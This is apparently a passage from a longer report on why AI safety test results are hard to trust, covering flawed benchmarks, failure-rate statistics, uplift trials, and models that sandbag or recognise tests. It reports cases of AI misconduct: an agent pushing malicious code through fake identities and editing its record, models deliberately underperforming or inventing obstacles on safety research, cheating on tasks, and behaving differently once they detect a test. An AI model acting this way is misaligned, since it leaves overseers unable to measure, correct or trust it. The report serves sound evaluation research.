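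If a model did better on the tests that guided its training than on new tests of the same behaviour, that would be a sign that training had fitted it to those particular tests. Evaluators can check for this by withholding some tests from the people who train the model. Detecting a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour during them would require other checks.

Test results are harder to apply to later generations of a model. Barnett and Thiergart treat existing and future models separately because developers can only infer what future models will be able to do. Results for version 3.2 might help a developer forecast what version 4 can do, but certifying version 4 would require testing it.

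### What defective tests do to a pass mark

All of this assumes that the tests mark answers correctly. Three audits in 2026 found that widely used tests often did not. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, and three experts independently reviewed each problem.

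OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company audited the benchmark after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. The audit covered 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for at least 59.4% of the 138.

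About 36% of the audited problems had tests that were too narrow and rejected correct fixes. In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. A programmer who fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. Another 19% had tests that were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests required fixes for three.

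OpenAI deliberately picked problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The o3 model solved those problems reliably, so an auditor would be most likely to find among them tests that accept wrong answers.

If certification required a high score on this benchmark, it could reject a good programmer and approve a model that had memorised the material. Suppose the pass mark for a programming assistant is 85%. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 flawed problems would score 83.6% and be refused, while a model could score higher because it had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning contained details from the software's release notes that helped it meet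 an unstated requirement.

When a benchmark measures a dangerous ability, a low score is reassuring. If a regulator used a benchmark with the same flaws to measure such an ability, it might clear every model that scored below 80%. A model that solved none of the 82 flawed problems and 92% of the other 418 would score 77%. The regulator would clear it, although its ability was well above the limit.

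OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which turned out to have similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that the company then audited this benchmark too. About 30% of the tasks had serious flaws, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. A model that failed all the flawed tasks could have scored at most about 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them. Knowing the error rate is therefore not enough to correct a score, and someone has to find the flawed tasks and repair or remove them.

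FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, had a higher error rate, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. Nearly all the problems are private, so keeping a test secret does not ensure that its answers are right, though it helps to prevent memorisation. Secrecy may also slow the discovery of mistakes, because fewer people can check.

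After Epoch AI corrected errors in FrontierMath, scores rose across the board and the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. People who had used the test to compare models were therefore not badly misled. But a certificate with a fixed pass mark depends on the score itself, and the correction could have moved a model just below the mark from a fail to a pass.

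Nobody designed these three benchmarks to measure danger, though OpenAI does track coding ability as part of its risk framework. Tests of dangerous abilities may have lower or higher error rates. To find out, their designers would have to audit the questions that models pass as well as those they fail. Many safety tests also use AI models as graders, which need checking too. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that rates a reply containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning. Anthropic recommends comparing graders with human experts, and the AI Security Institute already adjusts its graders to match experts' scores.

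### Whether safety depends on the context of use

The Ada Lovelace Institute's objection that safety is not a property of a model in isolation would hold even if every test were scored correctly. If the objection is right, a tester has to know who will use the model, for what, and with what supervision. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for the appropriate dose of a drug. A good answer may help a nurse who can check it against the patient's records, but it may harm someone who didn't mention a medical condition. No test of the model alone can show how often each will happen. On this view, evaluators should test the hospital's service or the pharmacy's chatbot in use, with its actual users.

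Some capabilities, however, are dangerous wherever the model is used. If a model can help an amateur make a chemical weapon, it matters little that its developer sells it for customer support. Bowen and colleagues therefore want results from testing the model without safeguards, since an attacker who bypasses the protections or steals the weights can also use the model outside its intended context. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download has little control over how people use the model.

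Tests of a model alone can justify restricting it if they reveal a danger that matters in every context, such as an ability to help make weapons. Reassuring results are not enough to approve the model for use in a pharmacy, because a model with no dangerous capabilities can still do harm through ordinary mistakes, such as giving a wrong dose. Testing a general-purpose model in every context before release is impossible. A certificate could cover the contexts that someone has tested and leave the others to the organisations that use the model there.

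### When a result expires

The AI Security Institute sees reason to test again when a model is updated or trained further, when it gets new tools, a better agent framework or a longer context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and when someone discovers a new way around safeguards. The institute would also test when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, during training or after release.

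Different changes undermine different results.

| Change | Results it puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | All of them |
| The product gains web search or another tool | Capability and behaviour results for the system |
| The context window gets longer | Results from short conversations and short tasks |
| Customers can train the model themselves | Capability results, and safeguard results that depend on refusals |
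| Outsiders release a better agent framework | Capability results, especially low scores |
| Someone discovers a new way around safeguards | Safeguard results, but not capability results from tests without safeguards |

The institute limits its list to "significant" changes but does not say how large a change must be to count, so a developer could call an update minor and keep its certificate. A stricter rule would require a fixed set of quick tests after every update, and a full retest if any score moved by more than an agreed amount. Since a full retest can take weeks, a developer that changes its product every month might rarely have complete results for the version on sale.

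An expiry date alone would not solve this. The claim for version 3.2 runs for six months, but a new agent framework could appear in the second week, and the developer would have no reason to announce that its inability argument had weakened. The issuer would need to watch for outside developments and have the power to suspend the certificate.

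## Calculating how much risk a clean test result rules out

Even when a test is sound and the tested version is the one on sale, customers will use the product far more often than evaluators can test it. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses will probably not show up in 1,000 test runs, but customers would encounter it about 100 times in a million uses. Evaluators can calculate how high the failure rate could still be after a clean result.

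### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each run with probability p, and the runs do not affect one another. The chance that n runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, so at some failure rate a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. That rate is easy to find:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

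Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call the shortcut 3/n the rule of three. The rule is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) told surgeons to remember it when they read about complication rates of zero, or when one of their own procedures has not yet gone disastrously wrong. They gave the rule for samples of more than 30.

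| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But a developer that wants to claim at most one failure in a million uses needs about three million clean runs. That is feasible for short questions with automatic scoring. At the time and cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, three million runs would cost about $500 million and take more than 5,000 years of running time.

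The same arithmetic applies to a perfect record of successes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

Whether a bound is low enough depends on how it will be used. *The First Positive* applies the rule to a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 samples. The condition is so rare that if the false-positive rate were at the upper bound of 3 in 13,000, only 1.7% of positive results would be genuine, whereas all of them would be if the rate were zero. A doctor therefore could not tell from the 13,000 clean results whether to believe the first positive one.

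### How attackers break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent, that they are a fair sample of real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. Evaluators can come close to a fair sample of ordinary use by taking prompts from recorded conversations. Such a sample doesn't represent attackers' requests, because attackers search for requests that make the model fail and then use those.

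A wording that gets a harmful answer may not take long to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the models they were testing. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering it harmfully, but a 19% chance with the most effective rewording.

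An evaluator who ran the original wording 1,000 times would almost certainly get a clean result and an upper bound of 0.3% on the attack's success rate. That bound would be correct for the original wording, but an attacker who happened to use the other wording would succeed at more than 60 times that rate.

An attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed, just as a longer conversation is more likely to contain a bad reply. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past a safeguard, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts would therefore fail against most people who spend an afternoon making 100 attempts.

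Real attempts are not independent, however, so the 63% can be too high or too low. If one request in 100 always gets through and the other 99 never do, someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. Someone who tries 100 different requests has about a 63% chance, and can then reuse the successful one or post it online so others succeed on their first attempt. A report that a safeguard blocks over 99% of attempts, such as the one about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, needs to state what counted as an attempt.

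Angell and colleagues tested how repeated sampling affects the chance of getting a harmful reply by sending 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once with its most likely response. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. If every reply had carried the same 1.6% chance of being harmful, all 313 requests would almost certainly have produced one. But 26% did not, so the requests must have differed greatly in risk.

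The single-reply test also hid a difference between models. Qwen2.5-7B, from Alibaba, tied with Llama at 1.6%, but reached 64% after 10,000 samples.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers of aircraft software had to make the same calculation long before AI evaluators did, and for much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers could expect to wait more than a million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

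They also examined two ways around the problem. In the first, engineers repair each fault they find, record how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program, run all three, and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 versions of one program a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

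Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could test whether failures are independent at the reliability that aircraft need, because shared failures would be so rare that looking for them would take as long as testing the whole system. In one of their examples, engineers could test for 100 years, see no shared failure, and still overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

AI developers make a similar assumption if they stack three filters that each miss 1% of attacks and multiply the rates to claim that only one attack in a million gets through. An attack that gets past one filter may well get past the others, particularly if the developer trained them on similar examples.

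Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, calculated that an assessor who sees 1,000 clean runs and has no other information should expect only about an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean. The chance that the next million will all be clean is about 0.1%. To predict many more clean runs than were tested, the assessor needs good reasons for confidence from before the test, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, or a long record with similar systems. The two researchers doubted that such reasons could ever be strong enough to support the most extreme reliability targets. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood still called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

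Testing can support a claim of one failure in 1,000 runs, but not one in a billion. For claims that testing cannot support, engineers have to rely on what they know about the design. The limits of testing do not show that aircraft software is unsafe. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software, but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

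Few people would demand a failure rate of one in a billion from a chatbot. But AI developers have less design evidence to add to their tests, because nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line or can check it against a complete specification.

### UK AISI's 122 runs

A test that does find failures also leaves a range of possible rates. UK AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in July 2026, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). That is 8.2% of runs. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of

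(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share (10/122), n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The result is about 4.5% to 14%.

Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in those runs belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, created fake identities, used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and edited its earlier activity when someone challenged it. Each step made the next more likely, so these actions provide little more evidence about how often agents start such an effort than one action would. It would therefore be wrong to divide 19 by 122 and report a rate of 15.6%.

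The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Wilson's interval assumes independent runs, so the real uncertainty is probably wider.

The 8.2% also combines seven models that behaved very differently. UK AISI gives enough detail to separate the two that misbehaved from the rest.

| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
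|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

A regulator who applied the pooled figure to Mythos 5 would understate its failure rate by more than half. The clean results for the other five models are also weak evidence of a low failure rate. If their 44 runs were divided about equally, each model had around nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

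These intervals cover only chance variation between repeated runs of the same exercise, not differences between the exercise and real use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. The evaluators had also allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The institute says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and more runs under the same conditions would not have changed that.

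### When a trial finds no significant difference

A finding of "no significant difference" in an uplift study does not necessarily mean that the model gave no help, though people often read it that way. The largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), shows why. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to carry out tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a common laboratory virus.

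Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with the models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

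Other results from the trial suggest that the language models helped somewhat. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

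A developer that wants to use such a trial as evidence of safety should set the largest acceptable uplift beforehand and check whether the whole interval falls below it. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, this trial would not have met it, because the upper end of its interval is 2.62. A trial would need about 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of meeting that limit, assuming that the models gave no help and 6% of each group succeeded.

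Even a much larger trial would have tested models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Newer models, or people who use them better, could produce a larger effect.

### Combining tests with other evidence

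Some statisticians think the rule of three throws away too much information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative" and argues for Bayesian methods, in which assessors state what they believed before the test (the prior) and update it with the results.

How much a clean test result should raise reviewers' confidence in a safeguard depends on how often they would expect a flawed design to fail. Suppose they have examined the design and think there is a 50% chance that it completely prevents a certain failure. If the design is flawed, they expect the failure once in 10,000 uses. A flawed system would then pass 1,000 test runs about 90% of the time, so a clean result raises their confidence only from 50% to 52.5%. They would need about 30,000 clean runs to reach 95%. But if they expected a flawed design to fail once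 in 100 uses, 1,000 clean runs would raise their confidence above 99.99%.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several rule-of-three bounds makes the estimate of total risk too pessimistic. If a developer tests for three separate kinds of failure with 1,000 clean runs each, each bound is 0.3% and the sum is 0.9%. But if the three true rates added up to 0.9%, all 3,000 runs would come out clean only about once in 8,000 tries. The correct 95% upper bound on the total is 0.3%.

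The main objection to Bayesian methods is that somebody has to choose the prior. The "safe anyway" assumption behind the Nimrod's safety case was in effect a very confident prior, and a developer with a product to sell may start from a similar one. Reviewers can ask for the conclusion under several priors, including one chosen by a sceptic. If the model looks safe only under the developer's prior, the tests contribute little to the argument.

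### Forecasting rare failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to estimate the risk of rare failures before they happen. Even a request that the model refused has some probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers estimate that probability for each request in a small test set, measure how the highest values grow as the set gets larger, and extend the trend to the number of requests expected after release.

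In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer by a constant. If the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴), the exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives about one in 460 for the riskiest request in 10,000, and a third division gives about one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could therefore foresee a serious problem from a test that produced no harmful answers.

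The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, checked such forecasts against larger sets of requests for help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their tests of the riskiest single request, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. That accuracy is enough to warn a developer about a problem, but too coarse to decide whether a model falls just above or just below a certificate's limit.

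Angell and colleagues use fewer samples to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request. They alter the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, sample from that version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if 250 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimate is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. By the rule of three, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would show only that the rate was probably below 0.6%.

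Both methods depend on the test requests resembling the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues did not test theirs against attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their test sets, whereas popular models receive billions of requests a day. Angell and colleagues worked with small models that answered single questions, not agents that work for hours. Their method also needs another AI model to recognise harmful answers, and access to the tested model's weights, which outside evaluators often do not have.

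## Checking whether the model held back or recognised the test

The calculations for clean runs do not distinguish between the possible reasons for a clean run. Version 3.2, the invented model, solved 6 of 40 discovery tasks when it worked alone. The model may be unable to do much better, as its developer would like to conclude, but the score would look the same if the evaluators had written poor prompts, if the tasks rejected correct answers, or if the model had recognised the exercise and held back.

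### Lower and upper bounds on capability

A success is easier to interpret than a failure because it sets a lower bound on the model's ability. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can do at least that. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a developer's security must guard against at least the abilities that tests have demonstrated. It should guard against more, but the tests do not show how much more.

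An inability argument needs an upper bound on the model's ability, which Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations cannot supply. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% illustrates. Models can also learn from their prompts, so one that is partly competent at each step of an attack might learn the rest from documents an attacker gives it. Its failure at the separate steps therefore does not rule out the whole attack.

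When the danger is misuse by people, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than the likely attackers could, and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) is one of their strongest tools. Suppose the developer trains a copy of version 3.2 on several hundred solved exercises, and the copy then solves 9 of the 40 discovery tasks, compared with the apprentices' 16. A non-expert with $1,000 and no access to the weights would probably get less out of the model than the developer's specialists did, so the safety claim still looks sound. If the copy solved 20, the developer could no longer rely on the original score. The training might have taught the copy something new instead of revealing what the model could already do, but that error would be on the side of caution.

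Fine-tuning also counters sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, because training on correct solutions pushes the model towards its real level. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the examples, as with known kinds of software flaw. There are no examples to train on for kinds of flaw that nobody has discovered. Fine-tuning can therefore give fairly strong support to version 3.2's safety claim, which concerns an apprentice's level of skill, but little support to a claim that a model acting on its own could not find a new route to harm. Any bound obtained this way lasts only until someone publishes better methods, so a certificate that relies on it should record what the evaluators tried and when.

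### How much a negative result is worth

Reviewers can calculate how much it should reassure them when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability. For example, they might put the chance that the model has the capability at 20% before the test. If the test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is present and never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers that chance to about 7%.

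Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability. The test would catch 140 of them and miss 60, and it would also clear the 800 harmless ones. So 60 of the 860 cleared models would be dangerous, or about 7%. In general, if p is the chance before the test and d is the detection rate, the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Now suppose that many dangerous models would hold back, so that the detection rate falls to 20%. The test would miss 160 of the 200 dangerous models, which would make up about 17% of the 960 cleared. The reviewers' starting estimate was 20%, so they would have learned very little. The developer's report would look the same in both cases, because it would show only that the model failed the tasks.

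| Detection rate | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 70% | 7% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 96% | 1% |

Repeating a test with a 70% detection rate would lower the 7% to about 2% if the second test were independent of the first. Sandbagging makes independence unlikely, since a model that held back once would probably do so again. If 30% of dangerous models held back on every test, even a test that caught all the others would miss 60 of the 200 dangerous models. The figure would stay at 7% however many times reviewers repeated the test, and they would need evidence about whether the model was holding back to lower it further.

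### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

The assumption of no false alarms can fail too, because a model can pass a test by cheating. METR had this problem in June 2026, when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not describe any of its figures as robust.

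When a model cheats on a task, evaluators cannot tell from that run whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving such runs out may also bias the result, because the model may cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest, and the remaining tasks would then be easier than the full set.

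If a regulator had set a limit of 40 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol passed would have depended only on the scoring rule. Setting the rule before the test would stop anyone from choosing it to suit the result, but it would not make the resulting figure more accurate. Evaluators would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again to get a better figure.

### Models that score below their ability

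Researchers have caught models sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, in tests that give them a reason to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 answered questions after learning that a high score would have bad consequences for it, such as losing the ability being tested and not being deployed. The released version of o3 underperformed in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of its training. During that earlier stage, o3 had come to reason more about being in an evaluation, but not in a variant of the test where a low score would block deployment.

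The 10.8% comes from a test that spelled out the incentive more bluntly than ordinary capability tests do, so it does not estimate how often o3 sandbags on those tests. But developers publish the thresholds at which they will restrict a model, and future models may learn about them from their training data.

A model can also underperform without any obvious sign that it decided to. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities work. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Telling the model to be careful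 widened the gap by half. In most of the sessions where the researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said the company had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as suspect but avoids refusing them openly. The motive matters a great deal for deciding whether to trust Astra with safety research, but less for setting an upper bound on its ability, because an evaluator who had used only the safety framing would have underestimated that ability whatever the cause. Running matched tasks under different framings takes fairly little effort and can reveal such gaps, but only those that depend on a framing someone thought to vary.

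### Evidence that models recognise tests

A model could hold back selectively if it could tell when someone was testing it, an ability known as evaluation awareness. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They examined an experimental training run from o3's development that preceded any safety training. During that run, the share of behaviour tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

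The run did not include any training on tests of that kind, so the increase was a side effect of training the model to be more capable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that this form of awareness stayed at zero on capability tests throughout the run. But they also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, and it increased on both kinds of test. In one example, the model reasoned about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its code. Metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.

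Later models appear to recognise tests more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for governments, warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, discusses the same problem. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that models get better at recognising tests with each generation. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may therefore look artificial to the next, and its results can overstate or understate how often the model will misbehave in real use.

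### Noticing a test and behaving differently

A model that notices a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. In the OpenAI training run, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in several tests but misbehaved about as often as before. To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, researchers have to change the awareness and see whether the behaviour changes.

In their scheming study, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to follow rules against covert behaviour, which reduced it from about 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert behaviour became more common when the researchers removed the models' awareness of the test, and less common when they added it. The 0.4% may therefore partly reflect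 how the models behave when they recognise a test.

A more recent OpenAI study found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they come across while working. Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones.

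The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting instructions planted by an attacker, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. These figures are correlations, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in opposite directions.

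This could also explain why awareness made o3 look better in the scheming study. A model that recognises a test of honesty can easily guess the right answer, but the right response to an unexpected warning is less obvious. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that awareness always improves a model's results, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is itself limited because they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and studied only six models.

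The effect of telling a model that it is being tested also differs between models. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a honeypot, a test that tempts a model to misbehave. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author tested the line in a single environment, spent only a couple of days on the work, and calls it very tentative.

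Fable 5.2 also cheated on a programming task with weaknesses that nobody had planted to tempt it, although it had cheated in almost none of peralice's other honeypots. Its good results on honeypots would therefore have been a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere. More generally, Barnett and Thiergart point out that a honeypot can reveal misalignment but can never provide robust evidence that a model is aligned.

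Developers do not always publish the figures needed to tell whether a model that recognised a test also changed its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports a high score for evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score is supposed to mean that the model's internal states connect the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit results.

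### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, strips out identifying information, removes the old model's last reply, and has the new model write a new one. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost 100% of traditional tests.

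OpenAI checked the method against what happened after release. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations and, for GPT-5.4 Thinking, registered predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance. Across all the releases it studied, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and past conversations may not resemble what people ask of a more capable model. The method would add little to the case for version 3.2, because the recorded conversations probably include few attempts to attack a power station.

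Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing. OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools' replies. At first, a classifier could usually tell simulated sessions from real ones. After OpenAI gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it was at the time and a database of past replies, the classifier did no better than chance. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warned in December that inconsistent replies can still reveal a simulation built from real conversations.

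Realistic details may not stop a model from recognising a test if the task itself is odd. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that, in the open-weight models it studied, awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. An evaluator testing whether a model would blackmail someone could fill a simulated company with convincing emails, and the model might still recognise the test from the task.

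### Inspecting the model's internal states

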